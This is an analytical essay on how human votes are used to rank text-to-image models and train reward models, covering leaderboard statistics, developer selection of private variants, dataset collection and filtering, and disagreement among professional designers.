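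About 15% of the prompts weren't usable requests for an image. Some asked for a CV or a video, and one consisted of the words "Random sfw". When Arena removed these prompts, strong models gained points and weak models lost points, as one would expect if people vote more or less at random on such prompts. For example, if a model wins 70% of votes on usable prompts but 15% of all votes are random, its overall win rate is 67%, and its lead shrinks from 147 points to 123.

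Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the other main leaderboard, which it launched in 2024 with 45,000 votes from the public. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the votes now come from "validated private evaluators", whom the company screens beforehand. Its staff curate the prompts, all in English, and spread them evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and game art, and nine abilities, such as lettering and anatomy. The evaluators get short hints about what to look for and pick the image they prefer. The result is an average over a planned set of tasks, whereas Arena's is an average over whatever its visitors asked for.

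Artificial Analysis replaces some prompts every month. It marks a prompt for removal if the higher-ranked model wins on it no more reliably than chance. This makes the remaining votes more informative about the ranking. However, an even split can mean either that the images are equally good or that people's tastes are opposed, and the rule removes both kinds of prompt. Over time, it should make raters appear to agree more than they would on an ordinary mix of requests, as happened when Hönekopp kept only the most and least attractive faces.

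### How large the gaps are

These were the top models on Arena in November 2026 and on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in September. The last column shows the leader's expected share of votes against each rival, calculated from the gap between their scores.

| Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks | Leader's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Arena** | | | | |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,428 ± 5 | 68,073 | 1 | |
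| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | 1,410 ± 9 | 6,547 | 2–3 | 52.6% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 1,400 ± 5 | 67,372 | 2–4 | 54.0% |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | 1,387 ± 12 | 3,082 | 3–6 | 55.9% |
| **Artificial Analysis** | | | | |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 ± 9 | 13,645 | 1–2 | |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1,189 ± 9 | 13,000 | 1–2 | 50.9% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1,171 ± 9 | 15,249 | 3 | 53.4% |

Arena uses the error margins on models' scores to work out each model's possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire score range is above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose ranges end above the bottom of its own. GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst's score could be anywhere from 1,401 to 1,419. That range is below the leader's (1,423 to 1,433) but overlaps with GPT-Image-2.5 Flare's (1,395 to 1,405), so Sunburst is second or third. Arena treats two models as tied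 if their possible ranks overlap.

Arena's top model is clearly first, but it should win only about 53 of every 100 votes against the runner-up. With enough votes, a ranking can establish even a very small difference. In Arena's separate ranking for art prompts, based on 953,510 votes, the top two models were only 4 points apart, which corresponds to a 50.6% win rate for the leader (Arena, 2026). Gaps further down are much larger, and the top model on the main board should beat the bottom one about 95% of the time.

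Extra votes reduce the margins, but with diminishing returns. On a slightly earlier version of the Arena board, the second-placed model had 2,697 votes and a margin of ±13. With 6,547 votes, its margin was ±9. The leader had ten times that many votes and a margin of ±5.

These margins only account for random variation in which votes were collected. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent when it calculates them, and warns that they may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt are correlated. They probably are, since people have stable private tastes. If each evaluator casts 50 votes and any two of those votes have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, and a margin of ±9 should be about ±17. The top and bottom models would still be clearly separated, but it would be less certain which model is third.

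### Who turns up to vote

Visitors to a public leaderboard choose to be there, and a popular new model can change who comes. In August 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, codenamed "nano-banana", drew so many people to Arena to make pictures that their requests also reached a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company had to filter out those requests.

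OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 shows how much a score can change after launch. On 21 April 2026 Arena (2026) announced that the model had entered in first place with 1,512 points, a record 242 ahead of the next model. That lead implies winning 80% of votes against the runner-up. Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) attributed the lead to the way the model plans layout and spelling before it draws. Two weeks later Arena revised the score, explaining that the new one reflected its "full user base". By November the score had fallen to 1,382.

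For the score to fall, something that the Bradley-Terry formula treats as fixed must have changed, such as the voters, the prompts, the image model itself or the zero point of the scale. Stronger competitors alone can't explain the fall, because under the formula a new rival takes votes from an old model without changing the old model's strength. Arena's explanation suggests that the voters were at least part of the cause.

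A similar puzzle appears at Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, when it still described its rankings as based on "blind user votes", a newly added model called HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. In September it was 85 points behind, in 28th place, although the gap between GPT Image 2 and GPT Image 1.5 had hardly changed (74 points, then 66). Private evaluators may have disliked something that the public enjoyed. But the prompts and the statistical method had also changed, and HiDream's first score may have been based on few votes.

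Operators also decide which votes to discard. In September 2025 Arena began removing people with statistically unusual voting patterns, on the grounds that their votes were arbitrary. This should remove bots and careless voters but, depending on how the test works, could also remove people with consistent but rare tastes. In May 2026 Arena found that some of its voters favoured whichever answer was on the left, and corrected for this on four leaderboards, none of them for image generation. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by randomising which side each answer appears on.

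### Testing in private, publishing the best

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined selection by developers, rather than voters, on Arena's chatbot leaderboard, using data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. Arena let developers test many variants of an unreleased model under codenames and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the published score by about 100 points.

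Some of the gain from such a choice is luck. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good image models and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives for a private test. Scaled up from the margins on the image board, the uncertainty in each score would be about ±21 points. The highest of the ten scores would on average be about 17 points too high, which is almost the gap between first and second place in November.

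Arena replied that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive after the release. That is true of the part caused by luck. But one variant may also lead because it suits Arena's voters especially well, perhaps by making colours more vivid, and new votes from the same kind of people will confirm that lead. The simulated gain of 100 points is far larger than luck alone would give at these vote counts, so real differences between variants must contribute to it. This is a problem if people elsewhere don't share the tastes of Arena's voters.

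Singh and colleagues also objected to how unevenly Arena shared its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, and 83 models with downloadable weights 30% between them. In an experiment, a model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Arena data in its training mix was raised from zero to 70%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the investigation after noticing that its own model appeared less often than others. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, that large laboratories simply build more models, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

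No comparable audit of an image leaderboard appears to exist, but parts of the criticism also apply to image leaderboards. Arena's rules on private testing cover image models too, and "nano-banana" was a codename. Exposure is also uneven. By the vote counts on the November board, Google's models account for about 27% of all appearances, Black Forest Labs' and Alibaba's for 15% each, and OpenAI's for 10%. These shares partly reflect how many models each company has and how long they have been listed, so they aren't evidence of favouritism. Between two versions of the board, however, the leading model gained over 4,000 votes while Google's highest-placed model gained none, perhaps because it had been withdrawn. Nobody has published a count of private image variants or measured how much they raise scores.

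Arena has tightened its rules since the dispute. It now labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. For scores published at launch, Arena (2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and removes the model if it isn't publicly available within two weeks. These rules address scores inflated by luck and releases that differ from the tested model, but a developer can still test several variants and keep the one that Arena's voters like best.

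### Two million votes from 145 countries

One remedy for a narrow group of volunteers is to recruit a much broader one. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) tried this in *Finding the Subjective Truth*. Both worked for Rapidata, whose service the paper promotes. They made 4,512 images from 282 prompts, using four models that are now old, and 144,292 people in 145 countries compared the images through mobile apps, casting over 2 million votes. Each pair got 26 votes on each of three questions: which image people preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd-looking things, and which better matched the caption. Only voters on the third question saw the prompt.

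The Bradley-Terry strengths, scaled to add up to 100 for each question, were:

| Model | Preference | Plausibility | Fit to caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

Stable Diffusion came last on preference but second on plausibility, so the three questions measured at least partly different things.

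The preferences were also mild. Even top-ranked Flux.1 was predicted to beat Stable Diffusion only 57.6% of the time. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney were so close (50.2%) that about 117,000 preference votes between them couldn't establish a winner. Stable Diffusion's last place is less certain because an error corrupted 19 of its 282 prompts (7%) and produced bland or senseless images. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen considered the effect negligible, but Stable Diffusion's predicted win rate against third-placed Midjourney was 47.8%, so a few losses caused by the error could affect its rank.

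A crowd this size nearly eliminates the error that comes from who happened to vote, but not the error that comes from which prompts were chosen. If a model's share of votes typically varies by 15 percentage points from prompt to prompt, a test with 282 prompts has a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way, however many people vote on each prompt.

Recruiting worldwide also makes the result depend less on students, Americans or AI enthusiasts. The voters only roughly matched the world's population, with too many from Africa, somewhat too few from Asia and more young people than old. The company could correct this by recruiting differently or giving some votes more weight. But it can't recruit people who don't use the apps, and it can't make voters look at the images for long. A session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average, so these votes record first impressions.

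Even with a perfectly representative sample, an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of people in one country prefer the left of two jazz posters and only 40% do in another country of the same size. The combined figure of 60% is accurate but describes neither country. With 26 votes from different people on each pair, a researcher can see that opinion is divided and check whether it divides by country or age.

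## How the large preference datasets were collected

Leaderboards collect votes to rank models. Researchers also publish large sets of votes, along with the images, so that others can train reward models. A reward model is a program that predicts how much people will like an image made for a given prompt. Developers can use it to score millions of images without asking anyone, but any peculiarity in the original raters or their instructions carries over into the scores.

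The earliest datasets held scores for single images. AVA, the set of competition photographs, dates from 2012. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, from 2022, has almost 200,000 ratings of generated images. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, trained its aesthetic predictor on both. The predictor then helped to clean the training data for Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. But training an image model on preferences requires comparisons between images made from the same prompt, which researchers began collecting on a large scale in 2023.

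For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators through a company. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues logged the choices of volunteers who were making pictures in a web app. Wu and colleagues employed contractors to build HPD v2. Annotators for RichHF-18K, described in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), marked the location of flaws in each picture. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MHP, a dataset that divides preference into four dimensions. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents HPDv3, the largest of these datasets.

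| Dataset | Size | Who judged | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA (2012) | Over 250,000 photographs | Voters on a photo competition site | Scored each photograph |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs | Annotators from a company | Rated each image, then ranked 4 to 9 of them |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 pairs, later 851,293 | 4,375 app users in the first version | Chose between two images for their own prompt, or called a tie |
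| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | 57 contractors | Ranked 4, 9 or 10 images |
| RichHF-18K (2023) | About 18,000 images | 27 annotators | Marked flaws and gave four scores |
| MHP (2024) | 918,315 pairs | 170 crowd workers | Scored both images on four qualities |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million choices | Paid annotators and Midjourney users | Chose the better image |

All but the last of these datasets are out of date as a record of what image models can do. ImageReward's annotators found deformed bodies in 21% of the images. If raters prefer a picture of a woman with two arms to one of a woman with three, their agreement has little to do with taste. Agreement on these older pairs may therefore overstate how much raters agree on images from recent models.

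Researchers still use the data. *ImageDoctor* (2025) presents a model trained on RichHF-18K. *FestDPO* (September 2026) uses Pick-a-Pic and the prompts from HPD v2. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model on 1.5 million pairs, nearly half of which came from the three 2023 comparison datasets.

### Where the prompts and images come from

Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts. ImageReward and most of HPD v2 relied on DiffusionDB, a public archive of prompts people had written for an image model. Many of these prompts contain stock phrases. Wu and colleagues found that about 15% named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mentioned ArtStation, a site where artists show their work. Such words can't guide an image model if they weren't in its training data, which would make comparisons between image models unfair.

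Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts. One prompt described the goddess Isis as high fantasy, in the manner of two named artists, as a Renaissance oil painting that was also hyperrealistic. ChatGPT reduced it to a plain request for a regal depiction of Isis. This removed a contradiction, but also nearly everything the user had said about style. Each model then drew Isis in its default style, so the votes partly reflected which default style people liked.

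As with Hönekopp's faces, raters agree more when the images differ widely in quality, so the agreement rate depends on which models made them. In HPD v2, two raters agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The overall figure of 78.1% averages all the model pairings, so including another weak model would have raised it.

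Ma and colleagues added real photographs to their dataset because they wanted it to include pictures better than any model could make. They gathered about 5 million images from the internet, scored them with an aesthetic predictor and kept 57,759 of the best. They trained their own predictor because the usual public one favoured oil paintings. Image models then generated images for comparison from captions of the selected photographs. Raters therefore compared only those photographs that the predictor had already scored highly.

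### Who the raters are

Kirstain and colleagues recruited raters for Pick-a-Pic through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They argue that someone who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, while a paid worker has to guess. However, a few enthusiasts can dominate the dataset. According to Wu and colleagues, prompts that appear more than 50 times make up 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's entries but only 4.7% of its distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues gave entries with frequently repeated prompts less weight when they trained their reward model, PickScore.

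After each choice, the app kept the winning image on the screen and replaced the losing one with a new image. One especially attractive image could therefore win many comparisons in a row, all judged by the same person.

Paid annotators are easier to train and check. Wu and colleagues paid theirs 20 yuan an hour, roughly $3, while the designers who compared posters for Zhu and colleagues earned about $90 an hour. In these papers, "expert" often seems to mean someone who was instructed in the task, rather than someone trained in art. Wu and colleagues list their annotators as "expert" in a table, but explain in the text that they were average people with no special training in art appreciation. Kirstain and colleagues' "human experts" were friends and colleagues. The annotators whom Ma and colleagues call specialists included students, freelancers, teachers and engineers as well as artists.

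The number of comparisons can also give a false impression of how many people took part. The training part of HPD v2 has 645,090 pairs from 50 labellers, or about 12,900 each. More pairs from the same 50 people would give a better estimate of what they like, but wouldn't make the group more representative. Of the 57 contractors (the labellers and seven people who checked their work), 50 were between 18 and 35.

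### What "better" meant

Pick-a-Pic's users chose the image they preferred, but most paid annotators had rules to follow. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to choose an attractive, undistorted image over a distorted one, even if the distorted one fit the prompt better. If two images were about equally appealing, annotators were to choose the one that fit the prompt better. In one example, the prompt was for a cat with two horns. The correct choice was a cat with something like elf ears instead of horns, because the other cat was blurry and badly formed.

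Xu and colleagues also told annotators to usually rank a well-formed image above one that matched the prompt better. One exception in their guide was a portrait of a cat dressed as Napoleon, where a slightly unnatural cat ranked above an image that fit the prompt much less well. Annotators were also supposed to rank less toxic images above more toxic ones. Before ranking the images, they rated each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, fit to the prompt and fidelity (how free it was of errors), and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted those ratings.

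Such rules are sensible if a developer wants to avoid mangled or offensive pictures, but they make agreement between annotators hard to interpret. Two annotators may both rank the elf-eared cat first because they like it or because the guide says to, and it would be labeled "preferred" either way.

Even without rules, a single vote combines several judgements. Zhang and colleagues show a pair of river scenes in which the left image is more attractive but the right one better depicts the two boats in the prompt. A vote for the right image could mean that the rater cared about the boats or found the picture prettier. A reward model trained on such votes can't distinguish these reasons, though it may learn that one of them usually decides the vote.

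Later datasets split the question up in different ways:

- MHP's raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality. The researchers then reduced the scores to a win, loss or tie, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 3 against a 2.
- RichHF-18K's annotators clicked on the flawed parts of the picture and picked out the words of the prompt that it got wrong. They then gave four scores out of 5, one of them for aesthetics.
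- VisionReward, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a checklist, breaks preference into around 63 yes/no questions.
- The raters for DyCoDataset-20K, a collection of 21,520 images presented in *DyCoRM* (2026), used a different list of criteria for each prompt and gave an overall preference at the end.

A long checklist makes it clearer what goes into a score, but somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much each answer counts. VisionReward uses a regression to set the weight of each answer, then adds up the weighted answers. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that VisionReward gives too much weight to traits such as brightness and cheerfulness.

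### One person per pair

Most of the pairs in these datasets from 2023 have a single judge.

| Dataset | People per item | Reported agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 1, plus an inspector | 65.3% between two annotators, on 40 extra prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | 1, who wrote the prompt | 68.0% between that user and an outsider |
| HPD v2, training part | 1 | None |
| HPD v2, test part | 10 | 78.1% between two annotators |
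| HPDv3, paid part | 9 to 19 | 76.5% "convergence" |

The percentages aren't comparable. Pick-a-Pic gives half points for ties, so random answers would score 56.8%. Ma and colleagues calculate convergence from how much annotators agreed on each pair, and report 59.9% for HPD v2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for ordinary agreement between two people, so convergence must measure something else or use different votes. HPDv3's higher convergence may reflect better annotators, but comparing real photographs with images from weak models would also raise it.

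Counting ties can also change the measured agreement within a single study. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties included as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49.

Using one judge per pair is a reasonable use of a training budget. A team that can pay for 100,000 judgements can label 100,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs ten times. Labelling each pair once trains the reward model on far more images, and individual mistakes partly cancel out over so many examples.

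With only one judgement per pair, nobody can tell an easy pair from a divisive one. If one labeller prefers the left image, 99% of people might agree, or only 51%, and the reward model gets the same label either way. Zhang and colleagues collected three judgements per pair in MHP, but averaged them to get the final result.

Even with ten judges, differences in taste can't be separated from noise without knowing who gave which answer. Wu and colleagues didn't record which annotator made each choice in HPD v2, and they acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from noise or from different aesthetic criteria. The public version of ImageReward also omits annotators' identities, according to Zhu and colleagues.

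Pick-a-Pic does have anonymous user numbers, so researchers can use it to study individual preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) learns the preferences of each of the 631 users with the most choices separately and tests the results on 50 held-out choices per user. But users judged images for their own prompts, so the data rarely include two users' judgments of the same pair.

### How filtering creates agreement

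Every team that paid annotators checked their work, usually by comparing it with other people's answers. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Zhang and colleagues disqualified people whose trial answers differed strongly from the majority's, which left 198 of 210 annotators. Inspectors then reviewed a fifth of the finished work, and annotators redid any that differed significantly from the inspectors' answers.

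Zhang and colleagues open their paper with the saying that there are a thousand Hamlets in a thousand people's eyes. Xu and colleagues also quote a version of it, but add that rankings of generated images can still reach a consensus. A team is likely to find consensus after it removes the raters who disagree most.

Other teams remove pairs instead of people. The builders of DyCoDataset-20K kept a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed on it. With five annotators, this rule would discard every 3–2 vote. In Zhu and colleagues' study, that would be nearly half of the data. The rule would also change how often two designers seem to agree:

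| | Designers | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 58% | 50% |
| Without the 3–2 votes | 73% | 67% |

The second column is more worrying. After filtering, five people tossing coins would appear to agree two thirds of the time, because the rule keeps the pairs on which their coins happened to match. A figure for agreement after filtering is therefore almost meaningless unless the researchers also report agreement before filtering, or at least the number of pairs they dropped.

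Ma and colleagues filtered HPDv3 at both stages. First, they had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. To qualify, an annotator had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. The artists reached 80% "convergence". If this means that a typical artist matched the group's answer 80% of the time, that artist would have only a 63% chance of passing. Someone who guessed would have a 0.6% chance, and someone with somewhat different taste, who matched the artists on 65% of pairs, would have a 12% chance.

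The training set included only pairs with a confidence above 95%. Confidence isn't simply the share of votes, since one published example has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine annotators in agreement. Suppose the rule were that at least eight of nine annotators had to agree. If 90% of people prefer one image, the pair has a 77% chance of being kept. If 70% do, the chance is 20%, and a kept pair almost always carries the majority's label. If three in ten people like muted colours and everyone else likes vivid ones, most pairs that differ only in colour would be dropped, and nearly all the rest would be labelled in favour of the vivid image.

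They also trained a model on a hand-picked set of examples and used it to choose which older pairs from HPD v2 to include. Only one person had judged each of those pairs, so agreement between judges couldn't be measured. The label on a pair that the model rated as doubtful may have been a mistake, or a sincere choice that the model's makers wouldn't have made.

Guo and colleagues criticise HPDv3 on these grounds, arguing that unconventional preferences are most likely to appear in the disagreements that the filters remove. I expect the filters also remove many careless ratings. Ma and colleagues publish response times for two pairs, and the fastest answer took 0.945 seconds.

 

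A team can catch careless raters without judging which images they prefer. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made judgments unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. A team could also show some pairs twice and remove people who often contradict themselves, which would still keep raters with unusual but consistent preferences.

Some newer projects use AI models instead of human raters. *PosterReward* (2026) describes a set of poster comparisons labelled this way, on the grounds that human annotation takes too long. Agreement among these labels shows that the models judge posters similarly, but it isn't evidence of what people like.

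### How a scorer can match people better than a person does

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human judges. Simple arithmetic can produce this result even if PickScore doesn't have better taste than people.

Suppose 70% of people prefer image A and 30% prefer image B. A scorer that always picks A matches 70% of individual votes. Two people chosen at random both pick A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time. The scorer's agreement rate is 12 points higher because it always picks the majority's choice.

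| Share who prefer A | Two random people agree | Scorer that always picks A is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Disagreement between raters limits how well any scorer can do. In HPD v2, two people agree 78.1% of the time, so even a scorer that always predicts the majority choice can match at most 87.5% of individual votes.

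Wu and colleagues report that their reward model, HPS v2, reached 83.3% accuracy on the HPD v2 test. They say it can exceed a single person's accuracy of 78.1%, but the two figures probably measure different things. The 78.1% is how often one person matches another, whereas the 83.3% seems to be how often HPS v2 matches the combined ranking of ten people, because the accuracies listed for each pair of image models are multiples of 0.25%, as they would be with one reference answer for each of 400 prompts. One person matched the combined ranking 85.0% of the time, slightly more often than HPS v2, although the person may have had a small advantage if their own vote counted towards the ranking.

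The ImageReward program matched annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other (65.3%), though the two figures come from different prompts. Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the program's score partly reflects how well it learned the researchers' standards. They also report that a single annotator matched the group's majority only 53.9% of the time. This is odd, since the majority's answer is the one that most annotators gave. Perhaps the researchers counted pairs on which the group tied as disagreements.

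PickScore's 2.5-point lead could also easily be due to chance, because with 500 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The paper's margin of ±0.142 covers only differences between training runs.

Kirstain and colleagues point out that the human judges were also at a disadvantage because they saw the prompt but didn't know what the user who wrote it had in mind. Someone who types "forest with ruins, photo" may be picturing a particular kind of light or ruin, which a stranger can only guess. A fairer human benchmark would be to have the same user judge the same pair again a week later.

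## Why professional designers disagree: noise, weak consensus or stable taste

Two smaller datasets are better suited than the large ones to showing whether raters disagree because of carelessness or taste. Zhu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both hired professional designers, had several of them judge the same items, and recorded who gave which answer. They found similar levels of agreement but explained them in nearly opposite ways. Zhu's team concluded that designers share a weak preference order obscured by noise, while Peng's team concluded that designers have personal tastes that averaging hides.

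### Nine questions for two panels

Zhu and colleagues had four current image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each make one image for each of 720 design prompts. Ten designers with 4 to 10 years' experience formed two panels of five. The style panel's prompts described a design's purpose and look, and the content panel's described its purpose and elements. Each question the designers answered had its own 80 prompts. The designers compared the four images two at a time without knowing which model had made them, and a Bradley-Terry model turned each designer's choices into a ranking.

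Mean tau is Kendall's tau averaged over the ten pairs of designers in a panel. The majority share is the fraction of the five votes that went to the winning image, so it is 0.6, 0.8 or 1 for any one pair of images. The last column counts the prompts with a majority cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).

| Question | Mean tau | Mean majority share | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
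| **Style panel** | | | |
| Overall preference | 0.159 | 0.744 | 12 |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 0.737 | 10 |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 0.734 | 7 |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 0.723 | 11 |
| Typography (craft) | 0.119 | 0.733 | 6 |
| **Content panel** | | | |
| Overall preference | 0.163 | 0.745 | 12 |
| Colours as described | 0.144 | 0.741 | 9 |
| Layout as described | 0.182 | 0.750 | 12 |
| Typography (correct text) | 0.224 | 0.767 | 5 |
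| **Five random rankings** | 0 | 0.6875 | 17 |

The paper gives 0.625 as the average majority share for random rankings, but that is the probability of a 3–2 split. The correct average is 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.3125 + 1 × 0.0625 = 0.6875. The designers' average of 0.741 is therefore about 5 percentage points above chance, rather than the nearly 12 implied by the paper's figure. The significance tests used the correct probabilities, so the designers did agree more than chance would produce.

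Designers agreed about twice as much on whether the text was correct as on colour harmony. How much they agree seems to depend on the question, since they agreed more about whether the right words appeared than about how well those words were typeset. But different designers answered these two typography questions, about different images, so the question may not explain the whole gap in agreement.

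Designers also disagreed about hallucinations, meaning elements that the prompt didn't call for, although spotting these has little to do with liking an image. For the overall-preference prompts, they marked each image as having no, minor or major hallucinations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 for the style panel and 0.17 for the content panel, slightly lower than for the rankings (about 0.19). On more than half the images, the designers split only between "no" and "minor". One designer reported major hallucinations in 3% of images and another in 26%. The designers seem to have differed on how large a departure from the prompt counts.

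### Sushi, films and photographs

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random sets of four items and five raters from three other datasets: rankings of sushi, ratings of popular films, and the HPD v2 test set, limited to its four best image models.

| | Mean tau | Mean majority share | Cycle rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 0.739 | 10.7% |
| Designers, all nine questions | 0.152 | 0.741 | 11.7% |
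| Films | 0.216 | 0.764 | 14.6% |
| Photo-style images (HPD v2) | 0.302 | 0.790 | 6.0% |

Designers agreed about generated posters and logos roughly as much as people agree about which sushi they prefer, and half as much as HPD v2's contractors agreed about photo-style images.

Agreement depends on how much the items differ, as Hönekopp's study of faces showed, so the difference in tau doesn't show that people judge photographs by quality but graphic design by taste. Even the four best HPD v2 models differed noticeably, with average ranks from 1.59 to 2.59, and the contractors had written rules about what to prefer. Four image models that are harder to tell apart, judged without those rules, might produce a tau closer to the designers'.

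### One weak order or two camps

Zhu and colleagues use the cycles to infer why the designers disagreed. If the designers shared a weak preference order and departed from it at random, cycles should be rarer than among random rankings. If they belonged to factions with consistent but incompatible tastes, the paper argues, cycles should be more common. All nine questions produced fewer cycles than expected by chance, and the difference was significant for four of them. The paper concludes that this rules out factions.

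It doesn't, because some factions produce no cycles at all. Consider two imaginary populations ranking posters A, B, C and D:

- **Weak consensus:** Everyone has the same underlying order, A, B, C, D. Each time they rank the posters, they have a 40% chance of following it and otherwise rank at random.
- **Two camps:** 70% of people always rank the posters A, B, C, D, and the other 30% always rank them D, C, B, A.

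In both populations, a random person prefers A to B 70% of the time (under weak consensus, that is 40% plus half of the remaining 60%). Two random people agree on a pair 58% of the time and disagree 42% of the time, which gives a tau of 0.16. Panels of five would produce these results:

| | Weak consensus | Two camps | Actual designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean tau | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
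| Mean majority share | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.741 |
| 5–0 votes | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4–1 votes | 39% | 39% | 36% |
| 3–2 votes | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| Prompts with a cycle | About 13% | 0% | 12% |
| Same choice when asked again | 58% | 100% | Not measured |

The two camps never produce a cycle because one always has at least three of the five votes, so its order wins every comparison. Even three camps with unrelated orders would produce a cycle on a given set of three images at most 5.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for five random rankings. The rate would rise above chance only if the camps' orders formed something like a ring, as in the earlier example of three voters.

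The designers' cycle rate fits weak consensus better than two perfectly consistent camps. Perfect camps would also split the same way on all six pairs for a prompt. But real camps would be less consistent, because occasional slips would produce some cycles, and so would a second source of disagreement, such as dense versus sparse layouts. The low cycle rate is therefore compatible with weak consensus, less consistent camps, or some of each.

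Designers could also have lasting differences in taste without forming distinct groups. Higashi found that raters' preferences between abstract and figurative art varied continuously, with no gap between the majority and the 28% who leaned the other way. Designers' preferences for dark or light themes might also vary continuously.

How a program should be trained depends on why designers disagree. Zhu and colleagues recommend training a single program for all designers, with more weight on the pairs they agreed about. This is sensible if designers share a weak consensus. If they fall into two camps, the program would learn the larger camp's ranking and consistently recommend the image that the other 30% like least.

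Having the same designers judge the same images again would distinguish the two populations, but the study didn't do this. The closest thing to a consistency check is that no designer's choices on a prompt formed a cycle. Random choices on six pairs would avoid cycles only 37.5% of the time, so this would be good evidence against random clicking if every designer answered all six pairs. But the paper also says that designers continued "until their ranking was settled", so the software may have skipped pairs whose answer it could infer. Even a designer with a clear ranking might rank the same images differently a week later.

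### How well one designer predicts the others

Zhu and colleagues also estimate how often a single designer would match the panel, as a benchmark for programs. They report 74.1% and describe it as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four. However, their formula divides the number of votes for the winning image by five, which gives the majority's share of the vote and includes the designer's own vote. By the same formula, five designers choosing at random between two images would score 68.75% on average, even though their votes would be unrelated.

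The vote counts allow a correction. In a 5–0 vote, all five designers match the other four. In a 4–1 vote, four of them do. In a 3–2 vote, the two designers in the minority don't match, and the three in the majority each find the other four tied. Counting a tie as half a match gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

In the 70% example, a panel of five favours the more popular image 83.7% of the time, so a designer from outside the panel would match its majority 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 = 63% of the time. The paper's own trained program, at 61.1%, is therefore close to human performance rather than 13 points below it.

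As with PickScore, a program could beat individual people by always picking the more popular image, which in this example would match the panel's majority 83.7% of the time. The paper advises treating any accuracy above 78% as a probable error, but researchers who did so could reject a program that had learned the shared preference well.

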